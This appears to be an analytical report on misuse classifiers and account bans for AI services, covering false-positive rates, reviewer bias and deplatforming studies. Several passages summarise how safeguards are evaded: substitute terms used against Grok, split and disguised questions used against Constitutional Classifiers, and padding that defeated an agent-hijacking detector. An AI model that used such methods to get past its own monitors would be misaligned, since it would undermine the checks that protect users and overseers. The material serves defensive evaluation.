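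The loss a ban imposes on a misuser, *F*, may also be small. A misuser may be able to replace a free account in two minutes, whereas a researcher could lose months of saved work. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish deterrence from incapacitation, which means removing people from a position where they can do harm, as when a court takes away a driving licence. A ban can incapacitate a misuser it failed to deter, but only if that person doesn't return. When returning is easy, a ban does little to deter or incapacitate misusers, while innocent users who obey it suffer the full loss.

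### When bans succeed and misusers adapt

If bans reduce misuse, they also lower the base rate, which makes the next round of flags less reliable. Suppose the service in the running example has only 100 misusers left among its 10 million accounts, and its classifier has the same error rates as before. The classifier makes 90 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones, so the PPV falls from 8% to 0.9%. Banning everyone flagged then does more good than harm only if *b* is at least 111 times *c*, up from 11 times.

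Reviewing flags also helps less than before. If reviewers still uphold 95% of correct flags and 5% of wrong ones, the service bans about 86 misusers and 500 innocent users, so 15% of bans after review are correct, down from 63%.

Screening can be useful even when its PPV is low. Jung and colleagues treat the crime rate as a result of enforcement. On that view, a classifier that deterred every misuser would have a PPV of zero, because all the remaining flags would be wrong, yet switching it off might bring the misusers back. A service therefore has to estimate how much misuse there would be without screening to judge the programme as a whole, but it still needs the probability that a flagged user is guilty to decide what to do about that account. It can take both into account by continuing to screen but replacing automatic bans with milder actions as misuse becomes rarer.

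Misusers who remain also tend to be harder to catch. In the earlier example, the classifier caught 885 of 950 casual misusers and 15 of 50 skilled ones. Banning those it caught leaves 65 casual misusers and 35 skilled ones. If the classifier catches each type at the same rate as before, its sensitivity on the next round falls from 90% to 71%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. The 100 who remain account for 60% of the original harm.

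Some people will also change their behaviour. Fontana and colleagues describe an audit of 43 Grok incidents that identified substitute terms people used to get past its safeguards. Techniques like these can spread even when the wish to misuse a service does not, as the Stable Diffusion groups show. One person who works out how to avoid a classifier and posts the method can lower the classifier's sensitivity for every misuser who reads the post.

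If misusers adapted in ways that halved the classifier's sensitivity to 45%, and there were still 1,000 of them, the service in the running example would make 450 correct flags and the same 9,999 wrong ones. Innocent users don't know they need to disguise anything, so the rate at which they are wrongly flagged would stay the same. Lowering the threshold to recover the lost sensitivity would flag more of them. Retraining the classifier on the new wording may restore its sensitivity without flagging more innocent users, at least until misusers find another way around it.

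## Controlled experiments on classifiers, reviewers and mistaken punishment

The error rates in the running example are invented. Researchers measure real error rates by running a classifier on cases they have already labelled as misuse or innocent use. Other experiments test the people who review suspicious cases and those who risk punishment.

### Rare attacks and flattering scores

Test sets usually contain far more misuse than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of programs that detect hijacked AI agents. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as email or a payment service, and an attacker can hijack one by planting instructions in something it reads. In the test sets that mixed attacks with innocent cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the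 cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors on synthetic records of agents' sessions. One had an area under the curve of 0.879, which is the probability that it ranks a random attacked session above a random innocent one. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and the base rate does not affect the score. At the chosen threshold, the detector caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of innocent sessions. If half of all sessions were attacks, about 80% of its flags would be correct. At a base rate of 2%, only 7.6% would be correct, and at 1 in 1,000, only 0.4% would be, or about 250 wrong flags for each correct one.

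*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested programs that detect prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions. If 1 prompt in 10 is an attack, a detector that wrongly flags about 1% of ordinary prompts has a PPV of 89%, meaning that 89% of the prompts it flags are attacks. The PPV falls to 43% if 1 prompt in 100 is an attack, and to 7% if 1 in 1,000 is.

Those two studies concern detecting attacks on AI systems, a related task. Three others concern screening what users themselves ask for or send. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) audits a commercial program that platforms for young people use to screen messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that scores conversations with AI assistants for 14 kinds of harm. Alfano and colleagues built a detector that monitors a model's internal activity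 for signs of cyber misuse.

| What the classifier looks for | Kind of task | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV at 1 in 100 | PPV at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hijacked agents | Related | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Prompt injection | Related | 99% | 1.2% | 43% | 7% |
| Fraud and abuse in English messages | Users' misuse | 89% | 1.3% | 41% | 6% |
| Harmful requests to AI assistants | Users' misuse | 79% | 5% | 14% | 1.5% |
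| Requests for help with cyberattacks | Users' misuse | 79% | 5.7% | 12% | 1.4% |

Most of these PPVs are new calculations from the published error rates. In every row, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct at the running example's base rate of 1 in 10,000. The error rates are per message, request or session, so errors would also add up over an account's lifetime.

Another popular score, F1, can hide large differences between classifiers. It combines precision and sensitivity into one number, which is high only if both are. In Ovalle and colleagues' tests on users' requests, their own classifier had an F1 of 88.8% and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had 88.5%. But when each was allowed to flag at most 5% of safe requests, their classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught only 46.6%. Reasoning models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold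 far enough to meet the limit makes them miss many harmful requests.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, because the true rate is rarely known. It also suggests checking interactions only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. An AI service could similarly run its strictest classifier only on conversations that have already turned to a dangerous subject. This would raise precision, but the innocent users in those conversations would be the hardest to tell from misusers.

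### Easy and difficult innocent cases

A false-positive rate depends on which innocent cases the test includes. At the same threshold, Alfano and colleagues' detector flagged 5.4% of the innocent sessions in their main test set but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Suppose 1 session in 1,000 were misuse and the detector caught 93% of those, the rate at which it caught harmful passages in the main test. Its PPV, the share of flagged sessions that were misuse, would then be 1.7% with the first false-positive rate and 14% with the second. Testing on innocent cases that are flagged a tenth as often raises the PPV almost as much as making misuse ten times more common.

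Abbasi and colleagues found a similar effect. Their detector flagged 12% of plain innocent sessions but 39% of innocent sessions designed to resemble attacks. At a base rate of 2%, its positive predictive value (the share of flagged sessions that were attacks) would be 11.7% if all the innocent sessions were plain and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

Shire and Kim searched public collections of real conversations and instructions for difficult innocent cases, selecting harmless prompts that discussed security, system instructions or related subjects. Their best detector wrongly flagged 31% of these, compared with 1.2% of ordinary prompts. If 5% of innocent prompts were of this kind, they would produce more than half of the false alarms, and the PPV at a base rate of 1 in 100 would fall from 43% to about 26%.

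Raising the threshold would not solve this. When Shire and Kim tested one version of the detector on their full set of difficult harmless prompts, about a third wrongly scored above 0.9, and most of the rest scored below 0.1. Vocabulary seems to be part of the reason, because a simple list of suspicious phrases that caught only 3.5% of attacks still flagged 23% of the difficult harmless prompts. Training the detectors on more harmless examples nearly eliminated the mistakes on prompts the researchers had written for the purpose, but left many on prompts from the public collections.

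The choice of innocent test cases therefore depends on what a company wants to know. A random sample of its own traffic gives the best estimate of how many flags will be wrong overall, while difficult cases show which users will be wrongly flagged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on misuse detectors for Google's models, measures false positives separately on difficult cases and on random traffic.

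The number of innocent cases in a test matters too. The program in Tuzhykov's audit made no false positives on the English test for romance scams, but that test had fewer than 120 harmless messages, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly have been as high as 3.2%. Using that limit and the lowest plausible sensitivity, Tuzhykov calculated that PPV could be as low as 20% at a base rate of 1 in 100, even though every flag in the test was correct. Showing that a classifier's false-positive rate is as low as the running example's 0.1% takes thousands of innocent cases. Even a classifier that flagged none of Alfano and colleagues' 3,217 coding sessions could have had a true rate of 0.12%.

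### Chemists, lawyers and security researchers

Classifiers can wrongly flag specialists much more often than other users, as Anthropic found with its first Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. These programs block questions and answers about dangerous subjects, and Anthropic trained one version to detect content about chemical weapons. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary chemistry exam questions but 26% of expert-level ones. If errors were independent, someone who asked ten questions would have a 14% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once if the questions were ordinary, and a 95% chance if they were expert-level. Larger classifiers that resisted attacks equally well made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

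The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original. The rate for chemists could be much higher than that average. If expert chemistry made up 1 in 1,000 requests and the classifier still flagged 26% of it, those flags would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate. One component of the new system, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

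Security researchers face a similar problem. At the same threshold that flagged 0.56% of coding sessions, Alfano and colleagues' detector flagged 5.7% of 750 harmless security requests. A stricter setting lowered these error rates to 0.09% (three sessions) and 2%, but security requests were then flagged about 20 times as often as coding sessions, up from about 10 times. The stricter setting also cut the share of harmful requests caught from 79% to 68%.

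The profession most often flagged by mistake isn't always an obvious one. Shire and Kim tried their detectors on texts from four fields, and one detector wrongly flagged 25% of legal texts, compared with 3% of computer code, 1% of financial texts and 0.2% of medical texts. The legal figure varied a great deal when they retrained the detector, but a simpler detector also flagged 25%. A company that tested only chemists and hackers could easily miss such an error affecting lawyers.

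A classifier with high overall sensitivity can still be weak at detecting the most dangerous misuse. Ovalle and colleagues' classifier caught 79% of all harmful requests at the 5% limit, but only 61% of those about chemical weapons. If such requests account for much of the possible harm, the classifier's harm-weighted sensitivity is lower than 79%.

### Attackers who try to avoid detection

Developers test their safeguards' sensitivity by paying people to try to get past them. In about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours of work, testers found one serious vulnerability in the production system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. That is about 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. Nobody found a method that made the model answer all eight of the test's dangerous questions in at least half the detail it would give without safeguards.

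Combining the small internal program with a separate language model stopped more attacks than combining two language models, whose scores were more closely related. This is direct evidence that a second test adds more when it works differently from the first.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful. Attackers split up their questions and asked for disguised answers. When the researchers applied two such methods to a difficult science exam, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A misuser whom the classifier misses may therefore do less harm than one who could ask openly. But because one method reduced accuracy less than the other, a skilled attacker might find one that reduces it even less.

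Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on their company's model through the detector. The share of all attempts that succeeded and escaped detection fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of 88 harmful goals, at least one attack still succeeded undetected, and the attacker had not been trying to avoid this detector. Someone who knows how a classifier works can sometimes defeat it with little effort. Abbasi and colleagues lowered one detector's sensitivity from 77% to 3% by adding 1,200 characters of padding to the planted instructions. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still have hijacked an agent.

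The choice of harmful test cases affects results, as does the choice of innocent ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports two tests of whether the model itself produces unsafe answers. On the older test, the model gave no unsafe answers to requests about non-violent crime. On the newer test, which uses longer, deliberately challenging conversations that resemble real use, 17% of its answers in that category were unsafe. OpenAI's sensitivity figures for the agent's two biology monitors also depend on the cases used to test them.

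### Flags that point to the victim

A classifier can correctly detect harm in a message from someone who has done nothing wrong. In Tuzhykov's test set, 365 of the 1,179 harmful cases were messages from victims of ongoing abuse or from people reporting it. The classifier flagged 95% of the perpetrators' messages, 90% of the victims' and 64% of those from people reporting abuse. Tuzhykov counted all of these flags as correct because a moderator should see such messages.

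Of the 1,074 harmful cases that the program flagged, 300 (28%) came from a victim or a witness, and those flags would not be correct grounds for a ban. The positive predictive value (PPV) of a flag can therefore be much higher for "someone should look at this" than for "this user broke the rules". The share of victims and witnesses could be quite different on a real platform, but a company would need to know it before punishing people automatically.

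*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) found the same confusion in a related task, detecting employees who steal data or otherwise threaten their employer. Ten language models examined 51 days of records from a simulated company. In one incident, a dishonest employee phoned a colleague named Chris and then logged in to Chris's account. All ten models connected the call to the login, but eight accused Chris. The other two noticed that the login came from an unfamiliar device while Chris was working normally on the usual ones. An AI service investigating a hijacked account likewise needs to distinguish the owner from the intruder before it bans the owner.

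Flynt's experiment gives a second example of a difference that F1 does not capture. Eight models had the same F1 of 0.80 for their final verdicts. During a period before any wrongdoing, six of them wrongly singled out about 1 of 48 innocent employees, a false-positive rate of roughly 2%, while another singled out 39, or 81%. That model's later, more detailed investigation cleared nearly all of them, so the early mistakes did not lower its final score. They still burdened the investigators and the innocent employees whose records were read. The exact rates are not reliable because the experiment had only one simulated company and three wrongdoers, but they show why a service should count its unnecessary investigations as well as its mistaken verdicts.

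### When a detector learns the test

Much of the labelled data in these experiments is synthetic, and a detector can learn how the researchers made the data instead of what misuse looks like. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, which reads the full text of a session, had an almost perfect area under the curve of 0.999 on the data it was designed for, but 0.520 on a second benchmark, barely better than guessing. It had learned to use clues such as the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of the innocent training sessions but fewer than 5% of the attacked ones.

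Less drastic changes also affect accuracy. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools the agents used, to imitate a company with unfamiliar software, another detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. Tuzhykov's program caught 94% of harmful messages written by Claude but only 19 of 28 (68%) written by Qwen, which was not used to produce the main test set. The Qwen sample is small, but it suggests that the headline sensitivity may be an overestimate.

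Labels are another source of error. Ovalle and colleagues used a panel of language models to label much of their training data, and the panel's verdicts matched the majority of three human reviewers on 88% of requests. The other 12% may be ambiguous. With this much disagreement, nobody can use such labels to show that a classifier's false-positive rate is 0.1%, because most of the apparent errors could be errors in the labels.

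A test set with perfect labels would still omit much of what determines net harm. Its designers choose its base rate, so it can't show how common misuse is on the live service. It also leaves out banned users who open new accounts and innocent users who stop asking about sensitive subjects.

### Reviewers looking for rare cases

Reviewers make different mistakes when real cases are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to searching luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 1 in 10 did, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

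Experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into radiologists' normal workload over several months. Cancer remained rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

An AI service's classifier reduces this problem because misuse is much more common among the accounts it sends to reviewers than on the service as a whole. In the running example, 1 in 10,000 of all accounts misuse the service, compared with 8% of flagged accounts, which is close to the middle condition in the luggage experiment. If rarity led reviewers to uphold 84% of correct flags instead of 95%, the service would ban 756 misusers instead of 855. The effect could be stronger after successful enforcement.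 Once only 100 misusers remain, less than 1% of flagged accounts are misusing the service, so misuse is as rare in the queue as tools were in the hardest condition.

Other experiments found the opposite mistake. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to decide whether faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to call neutral faces threatening. People judging whether research proposals were ethical showed a similar shift. Reviewers who behaved like this would uphold more wrong flags as real misuse declined.

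Feedback may explain the difference. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people classify coloured dots in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. People who learned after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to report a rare colour, as in the luggage experiment. Those who got no feedback became more willing to report it. Moderators usually don't find out whether a user really intended harm, so there is a serious possibility that they will flag too readily when misuse is rare. But colours are much simpler than conversations, and a written policy may keep reviewers' standards steadier.

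A company can measure how often its reviewers miss misuse, and how often they judge innocent accounts to be misuse, by adding cases with known answers to their queue. It should keep these cases rare and include innocent ones. A separate exam in which half the cases are misuse would recreate the conditions under which the radiologists did best.

### Seeing the machine's verdict first

A reviewer who knows a classifier's output may be too willing to agree with it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some ratings were deliberately wrong.

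| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. All three groups did about equally well with correct advice, so a company that checked its reviewers only on cases the classifier got right would not notice how often they err when it is wrong.

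The danger may be greater for account reviews, because every account in the queue has been flagged. Hiding the score would help only partly, since reviewers would still know about the flag. Mixing in randomly chosen unflagged accounts would make reviewers less certain that any given account had been flagged, but it would require extra reviews and reduce those users' privacy somewhat.

Advice can also improve decisions, particularly if it includes evidence the reviewer would have overlooked. One way to keep that benefit is to ask for the reviewer's own judgement before showing them the classifier's result. If the two disagree, a second person can look at the case.

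### Games with mistaken punishment

Economists have used games with real money to test how people respond to unreliable punishment. Rizzolli and Stanca ran an experiment in which participants could steal from one another. They varied the chance that a thief would go unpunished and the chance that an honest participant would be punished. Both kinds of error led to more stealing, but an increase in wrongful punishment had a larger effect than an equal increase in unpunished thefts. Participants' dislike of risk explained much of the difference.

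This result supports the view that false positives can weaken deterrence as well as harm innocent people. But on an AI service, detection and false-positive rates may not rise by the same amount. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% might raise the false-positive rate by only a small fraction of a percentage point, so an ordinary user might notice only the improvement in detection. The result matters more for a specialist whom the classifier often flags.

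Punishment can also leave an entire group worse off. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) studied a game in which each group member chooses how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone, and can then spend their own money to reduce the earnings of others. The threat of punishment usually raises contributions when people know exactly what the others contributed, but Grechenig and colleagues made that information unreliable.

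Participants were not cautious enough with unreliable information to protect the innocent, and they continued to punish one another even when the information was worthless. When it contained substantial error, punishment failed to maintain high contributions, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

Stronger penalties did not fully solve the problem in a similar game. In Ambrus and Greiner (2012), *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, members who had contributed sometimes appeared not to have. Groups earned less when members could impose moderate punishments than when they could not punish at all. When members could impose severe punishments, cooperation rose enough to offset the cost of punishing, but groups earned only about as much as they did without punishment.

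These games resemble an AI service only loosely. The players punish one another, whereas a company can apply a fixed rule, review the evidence and hear appeals. Cheating is also common in the games, and its effects are small. If one undetected misuser could cause a disaster, punishment might be worthwhile even at error rates that make everyone poorer in the games. But nearly all of an AI service's users are innocent, so the same false-positive rate would punish far more innocent people for each guilty one than it does in the games.

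## What studies of bans found about harm afterwards

How much harm a correct ban prevents depends on whether the banned person gives up, opens a new account or continues elsewhere. Most measurements come from social media, where researchers can count public posts before and after a ban.

### Two rounds of bans on Reddit

In summer 2015, Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum that ridiculed overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist one, but let their members keep their accounts. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) compared those members with users of similar forums whose accounts were about as old, active and popular.

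After r/fatpeoplehate closed, 21% of its members stopped posting on Reddit, twice the share in the comparison group. For r/CoonTown the difference was smaller, 19% against 16%. Members who stayed were about as active as the comparison group, but the gap between the two groups in their use of hateful words shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. Hateful language did not rise significantly in the forums they moved to. Members also founded replacement forums, which Reddit banned or which died out within weeks.

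This is good evidence that closing a forum can change how people behave on the same site, even if they keep their accounts. But the researchers built their word list from the two forums' vocabulary, so it would miss new insults. They also warned that the abuse may have moved to other websites.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two communities that moved from Reddit to websites set up by their leaders. Reddit banned r/Incels, a misogynist forum, in 2017, and in February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, from posting. The study covers each community's activity on Reddit in the 120 days before Reddit acted and on the new site in the 120 days after.

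| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who posted, before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People who posted, after | 38,510 (−52%) | 2,270 (−87%) |
| Posts, before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Posts, after | 2.67 million (−10%) | 411,000 (+15%) |
| Estimated immediate change in daily posts | −55% | −73% |

The last row is the study's main result, and it shows a much larger drop than the totals above it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fitted one straight line to daily posts before the move and another to those after it, then measured the drop between the two. Posting on The_Donald's new site later recovered, perhaps because of the protests after the killing of George Floyd, so its total for the whole period fell much less. r/Incels had been gaining active users, so it would probably have grown without the ban. Neither community had a comparison group that could show how much its activity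 would have changed without a ban.

If the forums did harm by drawing in new people, these bans helped, because far fewer people joined the new sites. The bans may have done very little to reduce any harm from what committed members wrote. Among posts about favourite targets, such as Democrats, on The_Donald's new site, the toxic share rose by 42% immediately after the move and then declined. The Incels showed no significant change in toxicity.

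### Moving to another platform

Displacement was almost complete when the social network Parler was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used panels that tracked the online activity of 112,705 Americans, including those who only read, and found that activity on similar sites such as Gab and Rumble grew while Parler was down. According to the Computational Social Science Lab's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, that growth almost exactly offset the fall on Parler. Unlike an individual ban, though, the loss of a whole site gives all its users a reason to move at the same time.

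The harassment forum Kiwi Farms was harder to replace. A study that HackerNoon republished found that a campaign to take the forum offline cut its activity, users and traffic by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users left, but half the core members stayed.

If account bans worked the same way on an AI service, counting the people who gave up would overstate the benefit. In the earlier example, the service banned 885 casual misusers who did 2 units of harm each and 15 skilled ones who did 200 each. If 87% of the casual misusers and half of the skilled ones gave up, the bans would stop 86% of the people but only 64% of the harm.

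Some banned users become more attached to the platform they move to. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, found that people banned from Twitter were more likely to stay on Gettr, a rival network, than people who used both networks. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, compared users of two communities banned by Reddit and concluded that conspiracy communities survive bans better than others.

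Banning a famous person seems to work better. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) measured attention beyond the platforms that imposed the bans and found that it still fell. Displacement is probably a bigger problem for AI services than for social media, because a fraudster who switches chatbots loses only a tool and may find another that works nearly as well, whereas an influencer who moves to a small website loses most of the audience.

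### Effects on people who keep their accounts

A ban can also reduce harm by changing what other people see and do. Thomas and Wahedi, who both worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once (*Disrupting hate*, 2023). They followed 26,359 people who had seen or responded to the removed members' posts, and compared audiences whose organisation had already lost its core members with those whose organisation had not yet lost them.

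Before the removals, people in these audiences saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day. Afterwards they saw nearly half a post fewer a day, a fall of about 10% that remained when Thomas and Wahedi left out posts by the removed members. The people who had viewed the most of the organisation's content reacted by viewing and posting more hateful material, but this increase reversed within two months.

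The design is strong because the timing of the removals depended on when investigators had enough evidence, not on what the audience was doing. But it can't show what the removed members did on other platforms, and it relied on Facebook's own classifier to decide which posts were hateful.

Twitter removed 70,000 accounts after the attack on the Capitol. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe and colleagues (2024) used a panel of more than 500,000 users to show that less misinformation circulated afterwards. Followers of the banned accounts who stayed on Twitter also shared less of it. In *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, Miller and Hendrix (2024) write that McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate the size of the effect, because the attack and the news coverage of it were changing what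 people posted at the same time.

*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) compared Twitter users with Reddit accounts that had behaved similarly before the bans, to try to account for other events around the time of the bans. The news sources that the Twitter users shared became more extreme immediately after the bans, then gradually moved towards the political centre. The Reddit accounts showed neither change. These results measure political leaning, and a person can share extreme news sources without harming anyone.

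The effect may also fade. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that content from a community of right-wing US leaders fell sharply after the same bans, with an odds ratio of 0.14 compared with a forecast from earlier data. Some of this fall was inevitable because the community had included Trump's own account. The fall later partly reversed.

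Most people who misuse a chatbot have no followers there, so banning them brings little of this benefit. Banning a propaganda group could reduce what its audience sees on other platforms, but only if the group can't produce the same material without the model.

### How often banned users come back

In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) used Wikipedia's records of accounts that belonged to the same person or organisation. They found 8,551 cases in which somebody opened a new account after a ban and Wikipedia then banned that one too. These people did so 32,661 times in total, nearly four times each.

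Accounts whose owners later came back had lasted a median of 18 days and made 15 edits before their first ban, compared with 4 hours and 3 edits for other banned accounts. Their owners also swore less. People who evade bans are therefore probably more careful and persistent than those who don't, and the share of harm that returns may be larger than the share of people who return.

Niverthi and colleagues selected their samples for comparison, so their data can't show what share of all banned users return. They cite a figure from Reddit that its moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders. If a service with that detection rate noticed 5% of its banned users returning, the true share would be 50%.

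Moderators often look for returning banned users by their IP address, but two people in the same place can share one. Niverthi and colleagues instead trained programs on behaviour, such as the choice of username, the pages a person edits and their writing style. One program, which looked for banned users among new accounts, had an area under the curve of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Another matched returning accounts to banned ones and usually ranked the right account first.

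Base rates are a problem here too. The early-detection test had about 42 innocent accounts for each account opened by a returning banned user, and a popular service may have thousands for each. A mistake would also be particularly unfair, because an innocent newcomer would lose an account for somebody else's offence.

### Banned users of ChatGPT

OpenAI's threat reports describe banned groups that returned or used other models. OpenAI (2024) announced in October that it had banned "Stop News", a Russian operation that wrote articles for fake news sites. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that a year later the operation was using ChatGPT again and making videos with other companies' tools.

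OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic had stopped to a group that OpenAI had banned the year before. It also describes people who used ChatGPT for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) and asked it how to automate more of the work with the Chinese model DeepSeek. Blocking a whole country doesn't keep determined people out either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who disguised their location to use a service that OpenAI does not offer in Russia.

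Some groups can do without the service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user also mentioned teams that ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers, where no company could ban them from using the models. OpenAI could not confirm that these teams existed.

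These cases show that displacement happens, but not how often. OpenAI can count only the returning groups it recognises, and it chooses which cases to publish. The reports also do not compare banned groups with similar groups that kept their access.

The reports are weaker still as evidence that bans avert harm. OpenAI usually judges an influence operation by the size of its audience, which measures what the operation had achieved but not what it would have done next. Most audiences were small; Stop News's main account on X, for example, had 172 followers in August 2025. In the hacking cases of October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the hackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. If that is right, banning the hackers probably slowed their work without preventing most of the harm.

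Correctly banning a fraud network prevents losses roughly equal to the money it steals per day, times the share of that money that depends on the model, times the number of days it takes to find a replacement. OpenAI's 2026 report describes a romance scam run from Cambodia, whose members wrote messages suggesting that they made thousands of dollars a day. Suppose the true figure was $3,000. The ban prevented $2,100 of losses if a tenth of that money depended on ChatGPT and the scammers replaced it in a week, but $135,000 if half depended on it and a replacement took 90 days. OpenAI can't tell which is closer because it can't see the scammers' conversations after it bans them.

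Losing sight of a banned user is a drawback, since OpenAI learned about the wider campaign from the Chinese user's requests. But a ban can help other companies if the service shares what it found. OpenAI routinely passes on technical details of the accounts it bans, and it relied on Anthropic's published report to connect the two companies' cases.

Rival services could measure displacement by checking how many of each other's banned users appear among their customers within, say, three months. This would involve sharing data about those users, including some banned by mistake.

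Until somebody does this, a service has to guess. The social media studies suggest that between about a quarter and all of the activity can continue elsewhere. On AI services, the lower end seems plausible for people who misuse a chatbot on impulse, and 90% or more for organised groups that have other models ready. The next table shows how much harm the average misuser in the running example would have to do for the bans to be worthwhile, leaving out the cost of screening and reviews. The unit is the harm of one wrongful ban.

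| Share of harm displaced | If the service bans everyone flagged | If it bans only after review |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 11 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 15 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 22 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 111 | 5.8 |
| 100% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

### What wrongful bans cost

Studies of these bans mostly measured misuse and its audiences, and did not follow people who had lost accounts by mistake. Far fewer users left after the team corrected the Meta system described earlier, which is one sign that too much enforcement drives people away.

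Studies offer a little evidence on whether bans make other users more cautious. On Reddit, members of the closed forums who stayed on the site posted no less than the comparison group. On Facebook, people in the hate organisations' audiences viewed and posted less of everything, and most of the fall in viewing was among those with the least contact with the removed members. They may have become wary or found Facebook less interesting. On Twitter, 443 of the 1,778 accounts that Buntain and Snegovaya tracked were inactive by April 2022, and only conservative users were significantly less likely to remain. Conservatives may have felt targeted by Twitter's rules, though some of the inactive accounts could have been suspended.

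These studies all concern public posting. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about an overdose or a computer virus is in a different position, because nobody else sees the question and they may have no other expert to ask.

Wrongful bans can also leave people more exposed to crime. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people use ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to carry them out. At that ratio, a classifier that flagged every conversation about a scam would be wrong three times out of four, often flagging people who were trying to protect themselves.

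Other wrongful actions result from deliberate attacks. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted Hui's account by November 2025, although OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the reason. Wrongful actions that an enemy provokes will tend to affect people who badly need their accounts.

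The cost of a wrongful ban can only be estimated roughly, using assumptions. Suppose a casual user loses two hours setting up another service, worth $50. A freelancer who works more slowly for a week loses $500, and a company whose product stops working for three days loses $30,000. If 95% of wrongly banned accounts belong to casual users, 4.9% to freelancers and 0.1% to companies, the average cost is about $100. If the share of companies is 1% and that of casual users 94.1%, the average is about $370. A service could therefore cut the average considerably by warning business customers before it suspends them, even if it made as many mistakes.

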